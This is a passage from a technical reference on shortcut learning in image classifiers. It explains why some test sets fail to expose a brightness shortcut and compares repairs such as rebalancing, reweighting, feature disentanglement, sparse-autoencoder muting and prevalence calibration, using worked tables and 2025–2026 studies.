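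Networks generally did better on the shortcut classes than on the others when tested on newly collected photographs or on photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects. Both kinds of test preserve most of the texture. On paintings, cartoons and toys, which have different textures, the networks did worse on the shortcut classes. Whether the same reliance on texture looks harmful would therefore depend on the test.

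In the most extreme case, a ResNet18 recognised 66 percent of ordinary pictures of window screens and 94 percent of the filtered ones. It seems to have relied so heavily on texture that the rest of the picture made recognition harder. But a window screen is a regular mesh, so its texture is also a valid way to recognise it. The results compare different classes, which may differ in difficulty, rather than networks with and without a shortcut. They are good evidence that a new test set can preserve a cue, but weaker evidence of how much harm the cue does.

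Standard benchmarks often have this weakness. *Spawrious* (2023) describes one whose test images come from later years than its training images but don't reverse any misleading link in the training images. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a way to recognise such tests. On many benchmarks, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also do better on the changed data. If the change exposed a shortcut, this strong positive relationship should disappear, because networks that gained ordinary accuracy from the shortcut would lose it on the new data. The relationship persists on most of the leading benchmarks they examined. Of the two-cue networks, the one with the higher random-split score does worse where both classes have the same light, as a well-designed test requires.

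Average accuracy can hide a shortcut even when some of the new pictures expose it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through standard benchmarks for groups of test pictures on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of the groups found contained more than half of the test set. Because the search looked specifically for such groups, it is less surprising that they exist than that they are so large.

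A developer who suspects a brightness shortcut can measure how much the classes differ in average brightness at a new site before testing there. If the same class is brighter by about the same amount as in the training images, overall accuracy at that site can't reveal the shortcut, although accuracy on pictures whose brightness suggests the wrong class still can. A site with no brightness difference is a better test, and one where the difference is reversed is better still. The same check is worth making for contrast, tint and background.

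## Removing the dependence on brightness

A developer who has found a brightness shortcut can break the link between brightness and label in the collection, remove brightness from the network's input, or change the training method so that the network relies on brightness less. For the running example, with a class gap of 1 and 100 pictures per class, the Gaussian model gives the following counts, which show the drawbacks of some of these repairs. All figures for this example are this reference's own illustration.

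| Mean brightness | Dark class | Light class | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30–0.40 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.40–0.50 | 38 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.50–0.60 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Above 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 62 |

### Photographing the missing combinations

The most direct repair is to take the pictures that the collection lacks. This collection needs 38 light pictures of the dark class and 38 dark pictures of the light class to make the counts equal in every row. A collection of 50 pictures would need about 19 new ones, and a collection of 500 would need about 190.

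This works only if the lighting caused the difference and the objects are still available. It can also fail if the new session contains only the missing combinations of brightness and label, because a network that can identify images from the new session, perhaps by their background cloth, could learn that the usual link between brightness and label is reversed there. Including some images of every combination in the new session prevents this.

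Software can sometimes generate the missing pictures. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes networks that detect fluid around the lungs, trained on X-rays in which the direction of the beam predicted the diagnosis. Adding generated versions of the X-rays with the other beam direction reduced the networks' reliance on this cue without making them worse at detecting fluid. All the methods compared used the same number of training pictures, so the gain didn't come from a larger training set. Like other synthetic pictures, the generated ones should be equally common in both classes.

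### Balancing the pictures already taken

A developer who can't take new pictures can delete some existing ones so that the classes match more closely in brightness. Cutting the larger class in each row down to the size of the smaller one leaves 62 pictures per class and removes 76 of the 200 pictures. The class gap falls from 1 to about 0.08, and a brightness threshold is then right about 52 percent of the time.

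The rows need to be narrow. Dividing the pictures only into light and dark at 0.50 and keeping 31 of each combination would also delete 76 pictures, but would leave a class gap of 0.36. A threshold near 0.58 would still classify 56 percent of the pictures correctly.

Stronger shortcuts cost more pictures. The share that remains after exact matching is

2 × [1 − Φ(d'/2)],

which is 62 percent for a class gap of 1, 32 percent for a gap of 2, 13 percent for 3 and 5 percent for 4. With a gap of 4, a collection of 500 pictures would shrink to about 23.

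Weighting the pictures wastes fewer of them. Each picture's weight in the training error can be the other class's share of the pictures in its row. Between 0.60 and 0.70, the 6 dark-class pictures each get a weight of 24/30 = 0.8 and the 24 light-class pictures each get 6/30 = 0.2, so both classes have a total weight of 4.8. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted pictures would be as informative with the formula

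(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which gives about 82 per class. Weighting fails when a row contains only one class, because every picture in it then gets a weight of zero. It also gives a few unusual pictures a lot of influence, and a large network may simply memorise them.

The next table uses the earlier calculation for small training sets, in which a better cue with a class gap of 2 is spread over 1,000 dimensions. It includes normalisation, which is assumed to remove brightness completely and nothing else.

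| Repair | Pictures per class | Original lighting | Both classes lit alike | Lighting reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 69.1% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| New pictures | 138 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Deletion | 62 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| Weighting | 100, worth about 82 | 64.6% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Normalisation | 100 | 65.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% |

When both classes are equally lit, deleting pictures does worse than no repair, because the deleted pictures would have helped the classifier learn the better cue. The simple rule behind these figures gives brightness only moderate weight. Real networks can rely on brightness much more heavily, and every repair is then more worthwhile. Even so, deletion should be a last resort when there are only a few hundred pictures.

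### Normalising and augmenting

Normalising brightness keeps every picture, but it assumes that brightness doesn't help identify the class, and it leaves some traces of the lighting. Removing the lowest spatial frequencies removes gradual shading as well as overall brightness, along with any useful information in the shading.

Strong brightness augmentation makes the same assumption and is less thorough, because shifts large enough to hide the cue also saturate many pixels. With 50 to 500 pictures, it takes extra training time rather than data. Normalising first and then adding mild augmentation is sensible, because the augmentation covers lighting differences that normalisation misses.

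### Giving less weight to easy pictures

Changing the training method is useful when the developer suspects a shortcut but can't name or measure it. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very simple network can classify a picture confidently, the picture probably contains a shortcut.

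They first train a weak network and record p(yᵢ | xᵢ), the probability that it gives to the correct label yᵢ of picture xᵢ. The picture's weight is

wᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

They then train a full-sized network, multiplying each picture's error by its weight and dividing by the sum of the weights in the batch. Suppose a batch has three pictures, and the weak network gave their correct labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20. Their weights are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.80, which become 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64 after dividing by their sum, so the picture that was easiest for the weak network has almost no influence.

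Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 9,000 training pictures per pair. The weak network had a single convolutional layer with four filters, followed by a classification layer. In one version, the shortcut was a faint pattern of random noise covering the whole picture. Each class had its own pattern, added to 30 percent of its training pictures.

A simple classifier given only a picture's weight correctly identified whether the picture contained the noise pattern 90.4 percent of the time. When the weights came from a full-sized network, accuracy was 70.0 percent, the same as always answering "no pattern." A full-sized network can also learn the ordinary pictures, so its confidence doesn't show which pictures contain the shortcut.

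After ordinary training, ResNet-56 did very well on test pictures with the noise pattern of their own class and poorly on those with the other class's pattern. After training with the weak network's weights, its accuracy was similarly high on both and on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only slightly. A second type of network gave similar results.

The benefit was smaller for pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the weak network could learn some of the real differences between such classes, so the weights also reduced the influence of useful pictures. They know of no procedure that guarantees that the weak network has the right capacity.

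Unlike a brightness shortcut, the noise pattern hardly changes the average brightness, and 70 percent of the training pictures didn't contain it, whereas every picture has some brightness. However, if the weak model receives only brightness and its probabilities are accurate, 1 − p is the other class's share at that brightness, so the method gives exactly the weights used for balancing above.

The original weak network would be too powerful for a few hundred pictures because it amounts to a linear rule over 3,072 pixel values, which can fit almost any labelling of 200 pictures. It would then assign high probabilities to all of its predictions, so the weights would be of little use. A statistics-only classifier is a better choice, with each picture's probability taken from a cross-validation round that left that picture out of training.

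### Correction methods compared in 2026

#### A planted brightness shortcut in 800 pictures

The most relevant comparison is in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). One of its datasets, Squares, has a brightness shortcut. Each picture shows a small red square on a plain background, and the network has to decide whether the square is dark or bright. In 98 percent of the training pictures, the brightness of the background indicates the answer. The training set has 800 pictures, with only 8 of each rare combination of square and background brightness, and the validation set has 200, with only 2 of each.

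A ResNet-18 trained from scratch was right on 97.5 percent of the validation pictures. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, it was right on 51.1 percent, and on only 1.8 percent of the worst combination. Delzer and Bender then tried to repair this network in five ways:

- Last-layer retraining adjusts only the final layer, using equal numbers of each combination.
- GroupDRO gives extra weight to the combinations with the highest error.
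- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network during further training if its output changes along that direction.
- CFKD generates altered pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher picks out those whose true class hasn't changed, and training continues with these added.

| Repair | Average over the four combinations | Worst combination |
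|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1% | 4.8% |
| GroupDRO | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 37.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 53.6% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 88.3% |

Last-layer retraining had almost no effect because the network had already memorised the 32 pictures used for it, which left little error to correct. Pictures the network had not seen would probably have helped. Retraining did better on a collection of ovarian follicle pictures with 93 of each combination, where average accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.7 percent. P-ClArC worked best on Squares when applied right after the first convolutional layer, so brightness may be easier to remove early in a network than at the end.

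CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favours it. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. Bender also co-invented CFKD. The method brought no improvement on one collection of tissue slides, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

Choosing settings was a problem for most of the methods. With two validation pictures of a rare combination, a network that is right half the time on that combination has a 25 percent chance of classifying both correctly. A developer who tries dozens of settings will therefore probably find some that look perfect by luck. This is less of a problem for methods with few settings.

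#### Separating the shortcut from the task

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares methods that divide a network's features into two parts, one for the task and one for the shortcut. During training, a penalty discourages any statistical relationship between the parts. One penalty uses distance correlation, which is zero only if two sets of numbers are independent. Another, MINE, trains an extra network to estimate how much information the parts share.

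They used handwritten digits with thin or thick strokes, chest X-rays of men and women, and retinal scans, some of them with an artificial filter applied. The filter altered the whole picture, so it is the closest of the three shortcuts to a brightness cue. The shortcut matched the label in 95 percent of the training pictures. The table gives the AUROC on test pictures in which this link was reversed.

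| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| MINE | 98% | 85% | 97% |

Rebalancing, which here meant showing the rare combinations more often, produced most of the improvement by itself. Adding distance correlation gave a clear further improvement only on the retinal scans. Distance correlation alone did little for the X-rays, probably because the task and shortcut labels were strongly related without rebalancing.

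The combination removed more of the shortcut from the features. In the retinal scans, a simple classifier could detect the filter from the task features 84 percent of the time after ordinary training, 80 percent after rebalancing, and 55 percent after the combined method. MINE removed a similar amount but took 501 minutes on the digits, compared with 3 minutes for the combined method.

Müller and Berens began with about 40,000 to 100,000 training pictures per collection. In a collection of 200, the rare 5 percent would be only 10 pictures, and showing them more often would mostly help the network memorise them.

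#### Muting shortcut features

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues) uses a sparse autoencoder to repair a trained classifier without retraining the classifier. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the classifier's features as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the original features from that list. Each number in the list tends to represent something more specific than an original feature does.

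The researchers use a set of labelled pictures to measure how strongly each number correlates with the presence of the shortcut. They set the 1 percent of numbers with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the features and pass them to the unchanged final layer. For brightness, a developer could correlate the numbers directly with each picture's mean brightness.

They tested this on Waterbirds and on skin lesions, where half of the benign lesions but 0.5 percent of the malignant ones had a coloured bandage. The table shows results for the combination with the lowest accuracy, using 25 or 200 labelled pictures of each of the four combinations.

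| Collection and network | No repair | Last-layer retraining, 25 / 200 | Muting, 25 / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 74.9% / 74.8% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 52.8% / 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 83.3% / 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 41.2% / 50.3% |

Muting has a clear advantage in ResNet50 when labels are scarce. In AlexNet, an older network, last-layer retraining did better than muting on Waterbirds, and also on skin lesions with 200 labels per combination. Retraining on equal numbers of each combination reached 72.1 percent on Waterbirds with AlexNet.

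Muting also worked with labelled pictures from a single class. For skin lesions, muting with 25 benign pictures with bandages and 25 without raised ResNet50's worst accuracy to 74.3 percent, so it needed no labelled examples of the rare combination. The autoencoder still trains on the features of the whole training set, and Ahsan and colleagues did not test it on a collection of only a few hundred pictures.

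#### Labels and rare combinations

Labeling a shortcut usually takes a lot of work, but a developer can compute a picture's brightness instantly. The main obstacle to using these methods against a brightness shortcut is therefore the shortage of pictures with rare combinations of class and brightness.

Other methods need no shortcut labels. CHORD, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, uses several pretrained encoders to look for images that resemble another class more than their own. It checks these candidates using the features of the network being corrected, then retrains that network's final layer with more weight on those that pass. CHORD was tested only on datasets with thousands of examples, and it works only if the network has already learned useful features.

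| Method | Shortcut labels | Rare combinations in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a weak network | None | None, but 70 percent of pictures had no shortcut |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | All training pictures | 5 percent of a large collection |
| Last-layer retraining | A balanced subset | Little effect with 8 of each, mixed with 25, better with about 100 |
| GroupDRO | All training and validation pictures | Partial repair with 8 of each |
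| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | A representative subset | Partial repair with 8 of each |
| CFKD | None, but an expert must judge altered pictures | Good repair with 8 of each |
| Muting | A labelled subset | 25 of each, or none if one class has pictures with and without the cue |
| CHORD | None | Unlabelled examples in a large collection |

### When brightness is partly real evidence

Suppose the light beetles really are paler, and photographing both species under both lamps shows that 0.04 of the 0.10 difference in brightness comes from the beetles and 0.06 from the lamps. Removing all the brightness information would discard evidence about the species. Correcting for the lamp alone is better, for example by photographing a grey card in each session and dividing the pixel values by the card's brightness. The developer should keep the card out of the training pictures because it could reveal the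 original lighting.

If the lamp's effect can't be separated in this way, the developer has to decide how much weight brightness should get. In the two-cue example, the score becomes

score = shape + k × brightness,

where each cue is measured in units of its spread. Shape has a class gap of 1. Brightness has a gap of 1 under the original lighting, 0.4 where both classes have the same light, and −0.2 where the lamps are swapped.

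| Weight on brightness (k) | Original lighting | Both classes lit alike | Lamps swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 69.0% | 61.1% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 70.5% | 66.5% |
| 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.4 costs 1.8 points under the original lighting and gains 1.5 points where both classes have the same light. The change is worthwhile if the share of future pictures from the new conditions exceeds

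loss / (loss + gain),

or 54 percent in this case. If the new sites have the lamps swapped, the gain is 5.4 points and the share needed is only 25 percent. Ignoring brightness completely is best only for someone who seriously expects swapped lamps. If one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, the developer should compare the total harm rather than the accuracy.

The same calculation can be applied to published results. On chest X-rays, CHORD lowered average accuracy from 89.8 to 81.6 percent and raised accuracy in the worst group from 31.2 to 71.4 percent. By this reference's calculation, CHORD raises accuracy on future patients if at least 17 percent of them come from the worst group and the rest resemble the original mixture. On Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, the threshold is about 8 percent.

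Another approach corrects the network's probabilities without changing its features. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that a network trained in the usual way adjusts its confidence to how common the disease is in each shortcut group. They studied collapsed lungs in X-rays, where the chest drain used to treat the condition can serve as a shortcut. Their two methods equalise this adjustment between patients with and without a drain, one during training and the other afterwards. Both methods did substantially better than the alternatives Kina and Petersen tested, and also work with frozen pretrained encoders.

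In a simplified version for beetles, suppose 69 percent of the training pictures under the strong lamp show the light species. A network that recognises the lamp may then add ln(69/31) = 0.80 to its log-odds for that species. At a laboratory where both species are equally common under every lamp, the developer would subtract 0.80 from the log-odds for strong-lamp pictures. At a laboratory where the light species made up 55 percent of the strong-lamp pictures, the developer would subtract 0.80 and then add ln(55/45) = 0.20. Estimating such corrections requires pictures of both species under each lamp.

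### Checks to repeat after a repair

The developer should first rerun the statistics-only classifier on the training pictures as the network receives them, including any weights. If the repair was meant to remove brightness from the data, the classifier's balanced accuracy should be close to that of guessing, and a permutation test can show whether any remaining advantage is larger than chance would explain. A repair such as muting leaves the data unchanged, so only tests of the network can show whether it worked.

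The brightness sweep and the swap test come next. After a complete repair, moderate brightness changes should no longer push the scores towards one class. If the developer deliberately kept some weight on brightness, the scores should move by about the intended amount. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* used paired X-rays to reveal shortcut learning that did not show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

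A successful repair should raise accuracy on pictures whose brightness conflicts with their label, and also in a held-out condition that lacks the original link between brightness and label. Accuracy on the random split is expected to fall, which isn't a reason to undo the repair. The final test needs pictures that weren't used to choose the repair. If the developer compared ten repairs on the same 60 conflict pictures, the best one's score is probably too high. The test also needs several training runs.

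The network may now rely on contrast, tint or background instead, so the developer should repeat the swap test for each of these. An automatic search may not find them all. Alavi tested a procedure that looks for shortcuts over several rounds and confirms each by editing pictures. The test used two picture collections, each with two planted shortcuts. The procedure confirmed the background shortcut in every run, but by the stricter of two scoring rules it never confirmed both shortcuts.
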